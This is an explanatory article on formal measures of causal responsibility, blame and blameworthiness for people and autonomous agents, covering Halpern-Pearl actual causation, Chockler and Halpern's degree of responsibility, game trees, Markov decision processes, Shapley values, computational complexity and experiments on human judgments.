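# Formal measures of responsibility and blameworthiness for autonomous agents

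## What does a degree of responsibility measure?

A degree of responsibility is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures an agent's part in bringing about an outcome. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several ways to compute one for individual people, groups and autonomous software.

An election shows why a number is useful. Suppose eleven people vote and Mr. B beats Mr. G. If the vote is 6–5, any one of Mr. B's six supporters could have reversed the result by voting the other way, but if it is 11–0, no single supporter could have. If a vote counts as a cause only when the result would have been different without it, the close election has six causes and the landslide has none. Counting every supporter as a cause in both elections hides the difference between them. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, used this example to argue for a graded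 notion. Their degree of responsibility depends on how many other votes would have to change before one person's vote became decisive, so it is 1 for each supporter in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide.

The degree of responsibility therefore measures how close an act came to being decisive. It does not measure effort, malice or a share of the damage, and the degrees need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, for example, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

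### Kinds of responsibility

Everyday English uses "responsible" for several different relations. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four of them. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a cause, though not necessarily the only or main one. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability means being open to a legal sanction, such as an order to pay compensation. Moral responsibility means that the agent is an author of the outcome or is open to moral sanction for it.

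Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition for both moral responsibility and legal liability, but there are exceptions. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four senses to safety-critical AI systems, notes that a person can be vicariously responsible without contributing causally, as an employer often is for an employee's negligence. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on board.

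Legal liability also does not have to follow the degrees. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at Ned's $100 bottle, the rocks hit at the same moment, and either one would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that under the American tort doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay, not just the $50 that her degree might suggest.

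Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before acting. If a child pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father, the child is a cause of the death and has a degree of responsibility of 1. But his degree of blame may well be 0, because he may not have considered the death possible.

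Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define the similar-sounding "degree of blameworthiness" differently, as how much more likely the act made the outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was burdensome. They say moral responsibility involves causation, blameworthiness and intention, but they keep the three separate because it is not clear how to combine them. They also acknowledge that other people might use "responsible" for what they call blameworthy. For Beckers, an agent must be responsible for an outcome to be blameworthy for it, and judging blame also requires knowing how bad the outcome was and how burdensome the action was for the agent. Because these terms are used so differently, it is safer to compare the measures by their formulas than by their names.

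The notions also differ in whether they concern something that has already happened (backward responsibility) or something that may still happen (forward responsibility). According to *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), philosophers usually understand forward responsibility as a duty to bring something about. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) uses the term for a power instead. A group is forward responsible for an outcome if it has a plan that is certain to prevent the outcome and no smaller part of the group has such a plan. A lifeguard on duty has both the duty and the power to prevent a drowning, while a strong swimmer on the beach may have only the power.

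Backward-looking notions are of limited use to an agent that is still choosing what to do, because there is no outcome yet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore expect autonomous agents to rely mainly on blameworthiness, which depends only on beliefs held before the act.

None of these measures settles whether a machine is a moral agent. Porter and colleagues hold that it is not, because AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. No legal system recognizes AI systems as legal persons, and the dominant view in philosophy is that they are not moral agents either. Some philosophers cite a lack of consciousness or understanding. Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control, which is enough to apply his definition. Baier and colleagues assume agency, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices.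 A high number therefore means that a piece of software is highly responsible only if software can be responsible at all. People who think it cannot be responsible can still use the causal part of the measures, for example to investigate an accident.

### Structural causal models

Many of the measures start from a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. An equation determines the value of each endogenous variable from the values of other variables. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables. If no variable affects itself through a loop, the context and the equations together determine exactly one value for every variable.

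Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a forest fire as an example. An arsonist drops a lit match, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Let MD be 1 if the match drops, L be 1 if lightning strikes, and FF be 1 if there is a forest fire, with 0 in each case if not. The context settles MD and L. In a dry forest, where either the match or the lightning is enough, the equation for the fire is

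FF = max(L, MD).

If the fire needs both, perhaps because the wood is damp, the equation is

FF = min(L, MD).

An intervention means setting a variable by hand to answer a "what if" question. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for MD with MD = 0, leaves the other equations alone and solves the model again. The notation [MD ← 0](FF = 1) means that there would still be a fire if MD were 0. The equations run in one direction only, so setting FF to 0, as a fire crew might, has no effect on whether lightning struck.

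These equations do not distinguish agents from forces of nature. The lightning and the match play the same part in both versions, so a measure that uses only the equations must give the lightning the same number as the arsonist. The modeler must decide which variables stand for the acts of agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this by marking one variable as the action variable, whose possible values are the agent's options.

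### Actual causes

Causal responsibility depends on claims about actual causes. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case, as in "David got cancer last year because he smoked heavily for 30 years." "Smoking causes lung cancer," by contrast, is a general claim.

The simplest test for an actual cause is the "but for" test, familiar from the law: but for this event, would the outcome have occurred? Write M for the model, u for the context and φ for the outcome. An event X = x that occurred is a but-for cause of φ if φ occurred too and there is some other value x′ with

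(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ,

where ⊨ means "makes true" and ¬ means "not". In the damp forest, the match and the lightning are both but-for causes. In the dry forest neither one is, because the other would have started the fire anyway. This is overdetermination: more causes were present than the outcome needed.

The test also fails under preemption, where one cause brings about the outcome before a backup cause can. Suppose Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered it if she had not thrown.

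Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 to handle such cases and updated it in 2005. Halpern's modification of 2015 is simpler than either. Here X can be one variable or several taken together, and X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If the variables in W had kept the values they actually had, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
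- **AC3:** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that one may freeze the variables in W at their actual values. To apply this to the bottle example, one needs variables for the hits as well as the throws. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not in fact hit, so one may freeze that variable at 0. The bottle then stays whole if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still hits and shatters the bottle, whichever variables one freezes at their actual values.

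Under the modified definition, each event in a case of overdetermination is only part of a cause. In the dry forest, the cause is the match and the lightning together. In the landslide, defeating Mr. B would take six changed votes, so any six of his eleven votes together form a cause, and a single vote is part of one. Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the more permissive 2001 definition, which allows contingencies (hypothetical changes to other variables), whereas the modified definition only allows freezing variables. If five other people had voted for Mr. G, a single vote for Mr. B would have been decisive, so under the 2001 definition that vote is a cause in its own right.

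The verdict also depends on which variables the modeler includes. Halpern adds three variables to the model of the dry forest to record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. In the actual fire, the variables for "lightning alone" and "match alone" are 0. With both held at 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning is now a full cause instead of part of one. Halpern regards this as a feature, because someone who includes the mechanism in the model cares about it. However, two competent modelers can then reach different verdicts about the same fire. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and defends the modified definition by its usefulness on examples.

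Porter and colleagues suggest defining cause by the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. An event passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have guaranteed it. If two assassins shoot a victim through the heart at the same instant, each shot passes the NESS test on its own, while under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition each is only part of a cause. Beckers argues for a counterfactual version of NESS. The choice of definition matters less for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blameworthiness, which works unchanged with other counterfactual definitions of cause.

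### Game trees

The equations for the bottle leave out whether Billy knew that Suzy had thrown, and whether he had decided to throw only if she did. Baier and colleagues think structural equations are too weak to model knowledge, agency and the order of moves naturally, and use game trees instead.

A game tree starts from a single state and branches at every move. Each state before an end point belongs either to a player, who picks an action there, or to Nature, which represents chance and picks one with fixed probabilities. Each action leads to one next state. A path from the start to an end point is called a play. Baier and colleagues label each end point E if the event of interest happened and ¬E if it did not, instead of attaching payoffs as game theorists usually do.

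Information sets represent hidden information. Each is a group of states that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart, so the player has to choose in the same way in all of them. A strategy gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each of a player's information sets. Baier and colleagues also assume perfect recall, which roughly means that players do not forget their own earlier moves.

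Their example is a coin game called matching pennies, in which two players each pick heads or tails and E happens if the picks differ. In the tree, player 1 moves first, but player 2 does not see the move, so both of player 2's states lie in one information set. If player 1 chooses heads and player 2 chooses tails, player 2 could have prevented E by choosing heads. But player 2 had no strategy that was sure to prevent E, because each choice works in only one of the two states. A structural equation is enough to show that player 2's choice made a difference, but the information set is needed to show that player 2 could not know which choice would work.

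*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that a causal model can be translated into a game tree. In that tree, but-for causes correspond exactly to what Baier and colleagues call causal backward responsibility, which a group has if it could have avoided the outcome by playing differently while everyone else kept to the same strategy. The correspondence covers only but-for causes, so it does not single out Suzy, whose throw qualifies as a cause only with the freezing that AC2 allows.

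### Markov decision processes

Researchers who build agents that plan over many steps mostly use a different formalism, the Markov decision process (MDP). Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, define it by four parts:

- a set S of states, the situations that can arise;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
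- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. This is the Markov property. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward that the agent can expect if it follows the policy from there:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′),

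where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ gives less weight to later rewards. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest possible value in every state.

Nashed and colleagues illustrate this with a power plant that supplies several neighborhoods. The state includes the price of power, the demand in each neighborhood and whether the plant is meeting that demand. The plant can raise or lower the price, and it can cut off any combination of neighborhoods. The transition function describes how demand responds to the price. The reward function puts outages, high prices and excess power on a single numerical scale. For a given state and action, the reward for an outage is the same however it came about, unless the state includes a record of the history.

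A basic Markov decision process (MDP) has one decision-maker, who sees the full current state. Any other agents are represented only through the transition probabilities. In a game tree, each agent has its own moves and knowledge.

### The Shapley value

When several agents contribute to an outcome, one approach is to assign a number to each group of agents and then divide the total among the members. Baier and colleagues do this with the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951. It imagines the agents joining a group one at a time, records what each adds on joining, and averages over all the orders in which they could join. If there are n agents and v(S) is the number for group S, with 0 for the empty group, the share of agent i is

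Sh(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The bracket on the right is what i adds to S. The bracket on the left is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With two agents, A and B, there are only two orders, and the formula reduces to

Sh(A) = ½ · v({A}) + ½ · [ v({A, B}) − v({B}) ].

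In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kilograms, and the fish die. Let v(S) be 1 if the companies in S could have saved the fish by not dumping, and 0 otherwise. Each company's share of responsibility then depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Lethal amount | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, B}) | Share of A | Share of B |
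|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 kg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Either company could have saved the fish by itself at 120 kilograms, but neither could have at 50. Their shares are still the same in both cases, because the shares must add up to the group's number, which is 1 each time. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for each company at 120 kilograms and 1/2 for each at 50. At 80 kilograms company B gets no share, although Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause.

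The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties that many people consider fair. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two problems are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that other rules exist, and use this one because it is familiar and standard.

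### What a measure needs as input

To compute a degree of responsibility, someone must first specify a causal model or a game, an outcome and the agent's options. The degree applies only to that outcome. An agent who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the one death and a degree of 1 for the survival of the five, and neither offsets the other.

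The modeler's list of options can determine the result by itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who acts with a gun to his head. He did not intend the act if the modeler lists it as his only option, but he did intend it if the modeler also lists refusing and dying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness also depends on the list, because it compares the act with its alternatives and is 0 if there are none.

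Measures of blame also need the agent's epistemic state, which consists of the situations it considers possible and a probability for each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the agent's utilities, because their measure takes account of cost. The degree of blame depends on which beliefs are used. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about its side effects has a degree of blame of 0 given his beliefs when he prescribed it, but may have a high one given the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature. His beliefs after the patient's death would give a third figure. Chockler and Halpern, whose formula works with any of these three epistemic states, note that different legal theories have used each of them.

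## How can a causal model grade responsibility?

Chockler and Halpern grade responsibility by counting the changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent's act. They use the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition of cause to determine which changes they may consider.

### The definition

As before, M is a causal model, u is a context and φ is the outcome. X = x is the act, such as a vote for Mr. B. AC1 and AC3 are the same as in the modified definition of 2015, but AC2 is different. One first divides the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and, roughly, the variables that carry its influence to the outcome, and W contains the rest. AC2 holds if, for some such division, there are a different value x′ of X and a setting w′ of the variables in W that satisfy two conditions:

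- **AC2(a):** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. If W had the values w′ and the act had been different, the outcome would not have occurred.
- **AC2(b):** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every set Z′ of variables in Z other than X, where z\* stands for their actual values. If W had the values w′ and the act had stayed the same, the outcome would still have occurred, even if one also put any of the other variables in Z back to their actual values.

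AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. Because the values in w′ may differ from the actual ones, AC2(a) alone would count too many events as causes, including Billy's late throw at the bottle. AC2(b) rules out many of them by requiring that the outcome still occurs under the contingency when the agent acts as it actually did.

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that causes under the 2001 definition are always single events, so one can grade each act separately. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

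dr((M, u), X = x, φ) = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that have to differ from their actual values for AC2 to hold. Holding a variable at its actual value costs nothing. A but-for cause needs no changes at all, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The only other possible values are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

### Votes, fires and gunshots

In the 11–0 election, let the variables X₁ to X₁₁ be 1 for a vote for Mr. B and 0 for a vote for Mr. G. To find voter 1's degree of responsibility, put five of the other voters in W and switch their votes to Mr. G. Mr. B now wins only 6–5. If voter 1 switches too, Mr. B loses, so AC2(a) holds. If voter 1 does not switch, Mr. B still wins, so AC2(b) holds. Switching only four votes is not enough, because the count is then 7–4 and Mr. B would still win if voter 1 switched. So k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

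In the 6–5 election, k is 0 for each of Mr. B's supporters, so the degree is 1. The five people who voted for Mr. G have a degree of 0 for Mr. B's victory because they did not cause it. The degree falls as the margin grows. It would be 1/3 for each of the winner's supporters at 8–3, and 1/501 at 1001–0.

The forest fire works the same way. The 2001 definition counts the match and the lightning as causes in both forests. In the dry forest, where either one is enough to start the fire, the match matters only if the lightning is removed, and vice versa, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the damp forest, where the fire needs both, each has a degree of 1.

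Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, apply the formula to a real case of overdetermination. Three police marksmen in London shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them from his house. The post-mortem found three wounds, each of which could have killed him. Any one shot becomes decisive only if the other two are removed, so each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the death. The barrister's aiming of the gun has a degree of 1, because the marksmen would not have fired without it. An inquest found that the shots were lawful, but neither figure bears on that finding because the formula doesn't include reasons or justification.

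Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to measure redundancy. Chockler and Halpern point out that a system cannot succeed without a component whose degree of responsibility for that success is 1. If three states of a program each satisfy a requirement that only has to be met once, each state has a degree of 1/3, and the program can lose any two of them and still meet the requirement. When many states have low degrees, either the specification is incomplete or the program contains unnecessary states.

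### The effect of the model on the number

The rock-throwing example shows how much the degree of responsibility depends on the modeler. The simplest model has three variables: ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's throw and BS for the bottle shattering. Its equation, BS = max(ST, BT), is the same as in the dry forest example. Suzy's throw becomes decisive if Billy does not throw, which is one change, so her degree is 1/2. Billy's is also 1/2, because this model cannot represent whose rock arrived first.

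The finer model adds the variables for the hits, SH for Suzy's rock and BH for Billy's, with the same equations as before. Billy's degree of responsibility is now 0. His throw matters only if we suppose that Suzy did not throw. AC2(b) then requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is reset to its actual value of 0, but the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit.

Suzy's degree in the finer model is 1, because no variable in W has to change from its actual value. With BT and BH in W and held at their actual values, Billy throws and his rock does not hit, so the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws. However, this test requires imagining that Suzy does not throw and that Billy throws and misses, although the story says that his aim is perfect. Halpern and Pearl offer a refined definition that lets the modeler bar contingencies that are too implausible.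 With this one barred, the smallest remaining change is that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.

| Model | Contingency that makes Suzy's throw decisive | Changes | Suzy's degree | Billy's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws only | Billy does not throw | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Throws and hits | Billy throws and his rock does not hit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Throws and hits, with that contingency barred | Billy does not throw | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

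Suzy's degree of responsibility could reasonably be 1, because only her rock hit the bottle, or 1/2, because the bottle would have broken without her. Of the two, Chockler and Halpern mention only 1/2 in their introduction. The formula does not settle which figure is right, because it takes the list of barred contingencies as an input.

The degree of responsibility can also depend on how k is counted. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) restates the rule with k as the size of the smallest W that works, so a variable counts even if it is only held at its actual value. The voters' degrees stay the same under this rule. Suzy's degree in the finer model becomes 1/2 even if no contingencies are barred, because her throw is not a but-for cause, so W must contain at least one variable.

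The choice of variables has a similar effect. Chockler and Halpern remodel the 11–0 election with one variable for voter 1 and another for the other ten votes. Switching five votes now counts as one change instead of five, so voter 1's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2, although the election itself has not changed.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which two voters control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both support Mr. B. If neither may split a block, the voter with 3 votes is not a cause of the victory and has a degree of responsibility of 0. If they may split their blocks, that voter becomes decisive when the other splits 4–4, and the degree is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the blocks had 1,000 votes and 1 vote.

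A degree of 1/6 therefore means little until one knows what the modeler counted as a single change. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the variables weights, which would solve the problem with the ten combined votes, but someone has to choose the weights. Halpern, who calls 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition", mentions two alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster and would give each voter in the landslide 1/32. The other depends on how many different changes would make the act decisive. In the example with split blocks, the voter with 8 votes could have voted in eight other ways, three of which (5–3, 4–4 and 3–5) make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree would be 3/8. Halpern has not worked out the consequences of this version.

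Once a model is chosen, the degree of responsibility is still not arbitrary. Halpern thinks it is an advantage that people who disagree about a cause have to say which model they prefer and why, as lawyers already do in court. Lagnado and colleagues are less optimistic and suspect that people are good at constructing causal models that favor their own side of a dispute about responsibility.

### Later definitions of cause

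The degree of responsibility also depends on the definition of cause, which Halpern and Pearl changed in 2005 because of examples like this one. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads and shoots his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading of B's gun is a cause of the death, even though the bullet came from C's gun, because the death would have depended on A's loading if B had shot and C had not. This contingency takes two changes, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

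The 2005 definition rules this out by strengthening AC2(b). The outcome must still occur even when only some of the variables in W take their hypothetical values and the others keep their actual ones. If C does not shoot and B does nothing, as actually happened, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading is not a cause and A's degree of responsibility is 0. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, note that the stronger condition also gives more intuitive results when programmers look for the code that made a program fail.

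In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern defines the degree of responsibility with the 2005 version of AC2 and also orders possible worlds by how normal they are. The formula is still 1/(k + 1), but a contingency counts only if the world used to test the act is at least as normal as the actual world. This general rule replaces the list of barred contingencies.

Halpern needs the ordering because some cases have the same equations but call for different verdicts. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the dry forest burns if there is a match or lightning. Any measure that uses only the equations must therefore give the bodyguard the same degree of responsibility for the survival as it gives the lightning for the fire, which is 1/2. Yet there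 was no poison for the antidote to counteract. The contingency that makes the antidote decisive is a world with poison and no antidote. Halpern assumes that people do not normally put either one in coffee, which makes this world neither more nor less normal than the actual one. It therefore does not count, and the bodyguard's degree is 0.

The ordering matters even more for omissions. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and none of them treats a certain patient, who stays ill. If the model has a variable for each doctor, each doctor's failure to treat the patient is a but-for cause of the illness, so all 100 have a degree of 1. With an ordering in which doctors normally treat their assigned patients and no others, only the patient's assigned doctor keeps a degree of 1, and the other 99 have 0.

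Halpern admits that this gives the modeler much freedom, since one can make any cause disappear by ranking the actual world as normal enough. The psychological literature provides some limits, because people tend to regard things as normal if they are frequent, morally right or conventional. But if moral rules help to fix the ordering, the degree is no longer purely causal, because it already includes part of the moral judgment it is meant to inform.

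The modified definition of 2015 needs a different count because it only holds variables at their actual values, so the number of changed variables is always 0. A natural substitute is to add the number of events in the joint cause to the number of variables held fixed, and divide 1 by the smallest such total. This gives each voter 1/6 in the landslide, where any six votes form a joint cause, and gives Suzy 1/2 in the finer model, where one holds BH at 0. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. An act with a positive degree under the modified definition would therefore have one under the older definitions too (leaving normality aside), but the reverse does not hold.

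### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. An agent usually has to act without knowing them all, and may be uncertain about two kinds of things. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is a question about the context. The doctor may also not know what a drug does to people with high blood pressure, which is a question about the equations. Chockler and Halpern combine a model and a context into a "situation", (M, u). With K for the set of situations that the agent considers possible before acting and Pr for their probabilities, the degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

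db(K, Pr, X ← x, φ) = Σ dr((M with X set to x, u), X = x, φ) · Pr(M, u),

where the sum runs over all the situations in K.

A firing squad shows how degree of responsibility differs from degree of blame. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has a live bullet and nine have blanks, and none of the marksmen know which rifle has the live bullet. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Before shooting, each marksman thought there was a 1 in 10 chance of having the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 · 1 + 9/10 · 0 = 1/10.

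An agent's degree of blame and degree of responsibility can be at opposite ends of the scale from 0 to 1. A marksman who is wrongly certain of having the live bullet has a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 0. The values are reversed for a marksman who has the live bullet but is certain of having a blank.

Suzy's degree of blame for the broken bottle depends on four situations that she considers equally likely before she throws. Billy may already have thrown and broken the bottle; he may throw extra hard, so that the two rocks hit together; he may throw normally, so that Suzy's rock hits first; or he may not throw at all. The models above give her degree of responsibility in each situation, and the last column excludes the contingency in which Billy throws and misses.

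| Situation | Probability | Suzy's degree | Suzy's degree with the contingency barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bottle is already broken | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rocks hit together | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Suzy's rock hits first | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy does not throw | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Degree of blame** | | **5/8** | **1/2** |

The modeler's choice about the implausible contingency still affects the result, although averaging reduces the effect. If Suzy watches what happens, she will know which situation she is in, and her degree of blame given her new beliefs will equal her degree of responsibility. Halpern recommends using her earlier beliefs when she is deciding whether to throw, and her later ones when she is judging what she has done. An agent can therefore calculate its degree of blame before it acts, but it can't calculate its degree of responsibility then unless it already knows the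 facts.

In the doctor's case, suppose that one patient in five has high blood pressure, that the drug always kills such patients, and that nothing else could have killed this one. The doctor who has never heard of the side effect still has a degree of blame of 0. If he had read the literature but had not measured the patient's blood pressure, his degree of blame would have been 1/5. If he had done both, he would have known that the drug would be fatal, and his degree of blame for prescribing it would have been 1. A lawyer for the patient's family would argue that he should have done both and that the court should therefore use 1.

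Using the doctor's actual beliefs lets him keep his degree of blame low by remaining ignorant. Using the beliefs he should have had avoids this, but somebody then has to decide how much he should have read and which tests he should have done, because the formula doesn't include a standard of care.

Chockler and Halpern also use an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer in which beliefs after the event matter. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. A cold costs the neighbor $300. Before anyone knows whether the neighbor will fall ill, the expected damage from spraying is 10 percent of $300, or $30. Then the neighbor catches a cold. Of every 30 people who catch a cold under these conditions, 20 would have caught it anyway and 10 caught it because of the spraying. Joe's degree of blame given this evidence is therefore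 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. His degree of blame is higher than when he sprayed because the evidence has ruled out the possibility that the neighbor was immune.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of both measures. They say President Truman was unquestionably, in their sense, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Deciding whether dropping the bombs was morally wrong also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness tries to take this into account.

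### The difficulty of computing the degrees

The examples so far are small enough to work out by hand, but the number of contingencies grows exponentially with the number of variables. If every variable has two values, each variable other than the act can be in Z, in W with the value 0, or in W with the value 1. With 10 such variables there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and with 40 there are about 12 billion billion. AC2(b) may require many further checks for each combination.

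Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work grows in the worst case. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No method is known that solves them quickly in every case. The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher, where even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as an NP-complete problem. Chockler and Halpern report or prove the following results for the 2001 definition:

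| Task | Variables with two values | Variables with any number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an act is a cause | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Computing its degree of responsibility | complete for FP with about log n questions to an NP solver | complete for FP with about log n questions to a Σ₂ᵖ solver |
| Computing its degree of blame | complete for FP with parallel questions to an NP solver | complete for FP with parallel questions to a Σ₂ᵖ solver |

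FP stands for functions that a computer can calculate quickly, not counting the time the solver takes, and n is the size of the problem. The second row of the table means that grading a cause is not much harder than finding one. A program can use the solver to check whether the degree is at least some value, halve the range of possible values, and repeat. With 1,000 variables, about ten checks are enough, though each check is hard.

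Computing the degree of blame requires a separate search for each situation the agent considers possible. These searches are independent, so they can run in parallel. But the total work still grows with the number of situations, and an agent comparing several actions has to repeat the searches for each action.

The later definitions of cause differ in computational complexity. Under the 2005 definition, a cause may have to consist of several events together. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that deciding whether something is a cause then becomes harder in general. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for single events and two-valued variables, for which it was only NP-complete under the 2001 definition. The degrees of responsibility and blame become correspondingly harder to compute. The modified definition of 2015 has lower complexity, which Halpern counts as one of its advantages.

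These results all concern the worst case. A voter's degree of responsibility in an election can be found by subtracting one number from another, without searching through thousands of contingencies. A designer can keep the calculation manageable by using a small model or one with a simple structure. But unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no fast program can compute exact degrees for every causal model.

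### Human judgments

Chockler and Halpern want to judge a definition of responsibility especially by how well it fits people's intuitions. Psychologists have tested this fit with team games, whose rules determine exactly how many changes would make a player decisive.

The first test Lagnado and colleagues describe is a 2010 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado. Each participant played on a team with three hypothetical teammates, and each player had to estimate the number of triangles in a complicated figure. In one version of the game, the team won if at least one player got the right answer. In another, the team won only if every player was within two of the right answer. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. The formula 1/(k + 1) explained the ratings better than a simple but-for test, and the ratings fell as k rose. But participants also gave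 more blame to a player who was off by four than to one who was off by three, even when both had missed the limit of two and the difference could not have affected the result.

Blame might also fall as more players fail because people divide a fixed amount of it among those who failed. In 2012, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this with a game that a team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. If all four fail, making A decisive takes two changes, so A's degree of responsibility for the loss is 1/3. If only C succeeds, one change is enough and A's degree rises to 1/2. If only B succeeds, A's degree falls to 1/4, because C and D would have to succeed and B would have to fail. Three players have failed in each of the last two cases, so equal division would give A the same blame in both. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had,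 as the formula predicts.

They also blamed C more than A when all four failed, which the formula does not predict, since k is 2 for both. The only way to make A decisive with two changes is to change C and D, but there are two ways to make C decisive, because one can change D and either A or B. The researchers therefore extended the formula to count the ways of becoming decisive, which is close to one of the variants Halpern suggests.

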